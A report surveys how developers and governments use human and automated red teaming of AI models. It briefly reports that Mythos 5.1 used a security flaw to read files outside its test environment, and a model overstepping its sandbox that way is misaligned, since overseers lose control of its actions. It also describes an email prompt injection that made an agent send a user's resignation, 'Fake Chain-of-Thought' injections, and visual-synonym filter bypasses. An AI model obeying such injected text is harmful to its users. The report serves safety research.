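OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes a stronger claim for automation. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send email for its user. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to write prompt injections against the agent. The attacker tested each draft in a simulator before choosing a final version. In one case, it planted an email containing a prompt injection in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to their boss.

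According to OpenAI, the attacker found "novel, realistic" attacks, including strategies absent from its human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports, but Nasr and colleagues' automated search had found no wholly new strategy. OpenAI's training may explain the difference, but the company doesn't say how many new strategies the attacker found or how large its human campaign was. Finding strategies that human testers missed would be more impressive if the campaign had many testers and ran for a long time.

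The resignation attack is realistic in the sense that a criminal could send such an email. But the automated attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so a real adversary might find different attacks. That access helps OpenAI fix weaknesses early, but it makes the automated attacker less useful for predicting which attacks will come first.

Human red teaming isn't always realistic either. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared three sets of human attacks with real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour. They grouped up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 clusters by topic. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, held 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red teamers'. Part of the gap is natural, because users also complain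 about unhelpful answers, while red teamers look for dangerous ones. But a red team that covers every harm on its list may still miss much of what goes wrong for ordinary users.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

*STAR* mainly tested how to organise human red teaming. Weidinger and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program assigned each person a rule to break, a level of aggression, a type of use to imitate and, in some cases, a demographic group to target. This let the researchers spread attacks across the range they cared about. They found, for instance, that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference.

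Two annotators judged each conversation, and if they strongly disagreed, a third read their reasons and gave a verdict. When an attack targeted a demographic group, annotators from that group found a violation in 45% of cases. Annotators from outside the group found one less often, in 30% of cases according to the paper's text and 39% according to a table. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes. However, red teamers from the targeted group were no more successful at attacking than outsiders were. Diversity may therefore matter more among the people who judge replies than among those who try to provoke them. An automated judge trained mostly on outsiders' labels could miss the same violations they do.

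Some of the annotators' disagreements were about principle, such as whether a story containing stereotypes breaks a rule against promoting them, or whether a model is at fault if the user tricked it. A developer has to settle such questions before it can tell an automated judge what to look for. The answers may also vary between countries. All the attacks in *STAR* were in English, as in most red teaming. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that testers elsewhere could replace race with a category such as caste.

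A much larger public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people attacked language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The organisers argued that red teaming would be essential to understanding the technology. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, said in an interview reported by CyberScoop that they wanted to tackle "the complexity of the interaction of this technology with human beings".

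*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants had 50 minutes to work on 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of all submissions. The card number challenge drew more than 2,000, and in over 1,000 of them a model revealed the number. Participants chose what to submit, so these figures don't mean the models failed half the time. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the models were rather hard to trick.

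The exercise opened red teaming to many more people, but the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance. Friedler and colleagues point out that this ruled out finding "unknown unknowns". Some participants doubted that the exercise was red teaming at all. In the *STAR* comparison, a quarter of the DEF CON conversations fell into clusters about passwords and personal or financial data, much as one would expect from the challenges. Adding participants does little to widen coverage if they are all looking for the same things.

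Automation has the same limitation. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the following year's event, where participants had to show that a flaw was statistically likely to recur. Software made the repeated testing less tedious, but human judges still worked through the weekend to assess every report. CSET's researchers concluded that such tools can't decide which kinds of failure to test for.

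### Harms that appear only in use

Friedler and colleagues, writing for the research institute Data & Society, raise a more basic objection that applies to both human and automated red teaming. They argue that red teaming works well when everyone can agree on what a failure is, such as a leaked card number, but badly for contested qualities such as fairness. They also argue that it can't capture harms that depend on how people and institutions use a system.

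Suppose an employer uses a model to summarise job applications, and the summaries are slightly less enthusiastic about women. No single summary would look like a failure to a red teamer. The harm from this bias depends on what the employer does with the summaries, how many other employers use the same model, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. Automated attacks on the model would not reveal any of these facts, however many prompts they used.

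Automated testing could solve part of the problem, for example by changing only the names on thousands of applications and comparing the summaries. But someone must first suspect that names affect the summaries, and the test still wouldn't show what happened to the applicants.

Friedler and colleagues note that red teaming has traditionally favoured people with advanced technical skills, and that finding flaws is useless unless someone has the resources and authority to fix them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) adds that the public knows very little about who does red teaming or whose values guide it, although companies and regulators present it as a protection against harm.

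Supporters of red teaming can accept most of this and reply that it is only one test among several. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and recommends treating the results as a snapshot under specific conditions. Friedler and colleagues want companies to combine red teaming with external audits, public consultation and studies of a system's likely effects on people. The two sides therefore disagree less about what red teaming can find than about how much it should reassure companies and governments.

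Red teaming may be useful for more than finding failures. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that it can also teach people about the limits of AI tools, according to a summary in the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*. An attacker model working alone can't teach people this, however varied its attacks are.

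## How do developers and governments divide the work?

Developers generally use people to look for new kinds of failure and to judge specialised answers, and use models to repeat and vary attacks at scale. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have given more of the work to models, but they and Microsoft still rely on outside experts. Laws in the EU and California address testing but let developers choose between people and models.

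### OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI mainly wanted people to test what it could not yet measure reliably. Ahmad and colleagues explain that outside experts are especially useful when a model gains a new ability, such as running code, because no good benchmark exists and nobody has enough experience to design one. Experts may also know things that a developer's staff do not. For example, scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biology experiments. Red teamers testing the image generator DALL-E got sexually explicit pictures past its defences by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones.

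Once people had found a problem, models could help turn it into a repeatable test. Red teamers found that DALL-E 3 had weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave some of their prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. OpenAI could easily reuse such tests on later versions.

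Ahmad and colleagues also wanted more automation because human red teaming is slow and expensive, and can harm people who spend their days reading disturbing material. They added that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. But OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) said that automated attackers tended either to repeat known tactics or to produce new ones that didn't work. The company valued people for the diversity of what they found and automation for its scale.

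By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its view of diversity. When it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI still called human red teaming critical, but said that human red teamers couldn't supply the volume or diversity of attacks needed to train robust models. An early version of GPT-Red had found a new class of direct prompt injections, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that an attacker model can discover something new, though it is a single example.

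OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3. It plans to expand this work "alongside human and third-party red-teaming" but gives no figures for human red teaming, so people may be doing as much as before while models do far more. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house so that criminals can't use it.

### Anthropic

In June 2024, Anthropic described human red teaming as a qualitative first step towards automated tests. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods a needed first step*, the company relied on specialists to test for problems such as election interference and extremism. It was also interested in using models to supplement manual testing. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reports that Anthropic thought crowdsourced red teaming offered more breadth than depth. It also wanted more funding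 for third-party red teaming.

Two years later, Anthropic was using automated attacks to test its main products. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran an automated attacker that tried to make the model carry out offensive hacking tasks. The attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try another route when the safeguards blocked it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that 5.4% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on another computer, so the successes are weak evidence about serious attacks. Anthropic also reported that more than 1,000 hours of red teaming produced only a handful of successful jailbreaks.

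Anthropic has kept several kinds of human testing too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, covers external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company says it still hires crowdworkers for adversarial testing, as it did in 2022. It uses both human-run and automated evaluations for chemical and biological risks. It also runs an automated audit of model behaviour and discusses the audit's potential blind spots.

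Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations itself. It gave outside evaluators different versions of the model, some without safety training, and considered their findings when deciding whether to launch. One outside partner noticed that Mythos 5.1 had used a security flaw to read files outside its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Outside organisations can use human testers or automated attacks, and their testing provides independence either way.

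Anthropic has continued to publish outside assessments. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card for Anthropic's November models includes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has therefore moved from an interest in automated red teaming to regular use of it, and still uses crowdworkers, specialists and outside evaluators.

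### Microsoft

In a case study published by the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, Microsoft described running weekly sessions of exploratory red teaming alongside large-scale measurement. The company used the examples that people found as starting points for larger test sets and to help decide which problems to fix first.

As Microsoft released more AI products, its red team could no longer test all of them by hand. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes PyRIT, an open-source tool the team built to help. PyRIT can generate prompts, disguise them, run multi-turn attacks and score the replies. It lets testers try many more variations of an attack and estimate how often a failure occurs.

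The team argues that people remain essential for three reasons:

- **Expertise.** A model may recognise hate speech reliably, but be a poor judge of specialised answers about medicine, hacking or chemical weapons.
- **Cultural knowledge.** Harm can depend on language and local politics, while most safety research has focused on English and Western settings.
- **Emotional judgement.** Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a chatbot has responded well to a user in distress.

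All three arguments mainly support having people choose what to test and judge the results, and offer weaker support for having them write every attack. A doctor could define dangerous medical advice, let an attacker model produce thousands of questions, and then check the doubtful answers.

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Through it, Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red team when the work requires knowledge of a particular language, region or type of attack. The company now says that outside expertise is "no longer supplemental" and is in many cases essential. It has thus moved towards involving more outsiders, even as its own researchers train attacker models.

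The scale of this commitment is hard to judge. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000. If every lab received the same, the total would be $450,000, which is small for a company of Microsoft's size. The gifts come without conditions, so the labs do not have to red team anything for Microsoft. That protects their independence, but the number of labs is therefore a poor guide to how much outside testing Microsoft's products will get. The specialist network could matter more, but Microsoft hasn't said how many people will join it or what they will test.

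### Meta, Google and specialist tools

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes a similar mix of human and automated red teaming. Experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and particular languages looked for risks, and Meta used what they found to improve its safety tests and training data. It also used automated methods to produce more adversarial prompts for training. Later that year, Meta researchers introduced GOAT, an attacker model that converses with the target model and chooses among seven known jailbreak techniques as it goes. They wanted GOAT to cover known risks so that human testers could look for new ones.

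In *STAR*, Google DeepMind researchers automated a different part of the job, using a program to assign tasks to the people who wrote the attacks. Fabian (2026), Google's head of red teams, recommends in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that red teams automate their manual exercises piece by piece, but the advice concerns attacks on organisations' computer systems, not tests of AI models.

Some tools are meant for experts in a single field. The consultancy Faculty worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on ARES, which generates many varied questions to test whether a model would help with biological threats. Faculty says in *Beyond manual red teaming* that it wants to support experts, not replace them. The company has a product to promote, but like Microsoft, it reasons that writing many questions takes up experts' time, while judging the answers needs their knowledge.

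### What red teamers think of the tools

Red teamers outside the leading AI companies may get much less help from automation. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. In the 15 main interviews, 11 people had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't meet their needs. One, who monitored a social media company's comment-writing bot, said robots "lack the emotional capacity" to understand some harmful content.

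A few interviewees did use AI for narrower jobs. One red teamer needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a system but could find little online, so they used ChatGPT to rewrite one false story in many ways without making it less convincing. The whole team adopted the method. Another interviewee thought that experts would have to write the first examples and principles in each field before an automated tool could learn to attack it. OpenAI used red teamers' prompts for DALL-E 3 in a similar way.

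The interviews are weak evidence about the best attacker models. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and all the interviews took place before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which the participants couldn't have used anyway. Their complaints show only that they lacked useful automated tools, and a better tool might change their minds.

But some of their problems came from how their organizations ran red teaming, not from the quality of the tools. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, when changes were expensive. One said a boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another participant's team paused the sensors connected to an AI weather system, and managers ordered the team to stop the attacks. A better attacker model would do little to help at a company like that, because managers would ignore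 most of the additional failures it found.

Other red teamers had little freedom to explore. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if the bot would repeat the terms. A model could probably do this work faster, but it would be just as likely to miss harms that were not on the list.

Automation may not spare people from disturbing material either. One interviewee pointed out that people have to label harmful content to train the tools meant to automate the labeling. Ren and colleagues found that most companies offered their red teamers no formal psychological support. One participant told them that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because the managers thought women were less likely to quit.

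### Prize contests

AI companies still pay for human attacks. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, its online platform for red-teaming contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. It was Gray Swan's largest competition so far. A human participant must drive each agent under test, and the company bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

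The sponsors presumably expect people to find attacks that their own tests have missed. Another reason to pay for a contest is that human attacks provide a benchmark for automated ones. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of an earlier Gray Swan contest. A contest also lets several companies test their models against the same people.

Finding good contestants is getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the Arena opened in September 2024, clever red teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, such as the ability to set up a web page with hidden text, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The platform's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be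 shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep members involved.

Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites its best performers to work on real products. Fredrikson thinks that even an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan depends on a supply of red teamers, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. It also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. These contests can test for dangers that are too risky to explore in public, but outsiders learn less from them.

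### Laws and official guidance

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't specify whether people or models should write the attacks. These developers can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

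California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks and disclose how much third parties were involved, but it does not require them to use third parties. Anthropic has written a compliance framework that covers both the California law and the EU code, and engages external evaluators under it. Regulation may therefore be helping to preserve a role for outside testers, but a developer could meet these rules even if those testers automated most of their attacks.

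Most other official texts are advisory. The 2023 US executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red teaming, as Ahmad and colleagues note. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, NIST had published a voluntary profile for managing the risks of generative AI, which says that AI-led red teaming can be cheaper than using people alone and that each may be better at bringing out different harms. The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute also covers automated tools and manual red teaming separately.

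Governments also work directly with developers on testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes agreements with the US centre, which is part of NIST, and with the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft and the US centre plan to develop shared datasets and procedures that make adversarial tests more systematic and reproducible. Tests of this kind are usually easier to automate than an open-ended search for new problems, so this work may improve measurement more than discovery.

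Industry guidance puts more weight on automation than Microsoft's red team does. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used advice on software security, issued a guide to red teaming generative AI in early 2025. The guide treats automated tools, planning and realistic scenarios as central, and gives human experts a supporting role on "nuanced issues" (OWASP, 2025). OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the possible points of attack, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Attacker models have proved effective mainly at exploitation. Planning and impact assessment depend more on what an organisation wants to protect, and remediation depends on whether its managers are willing to act.
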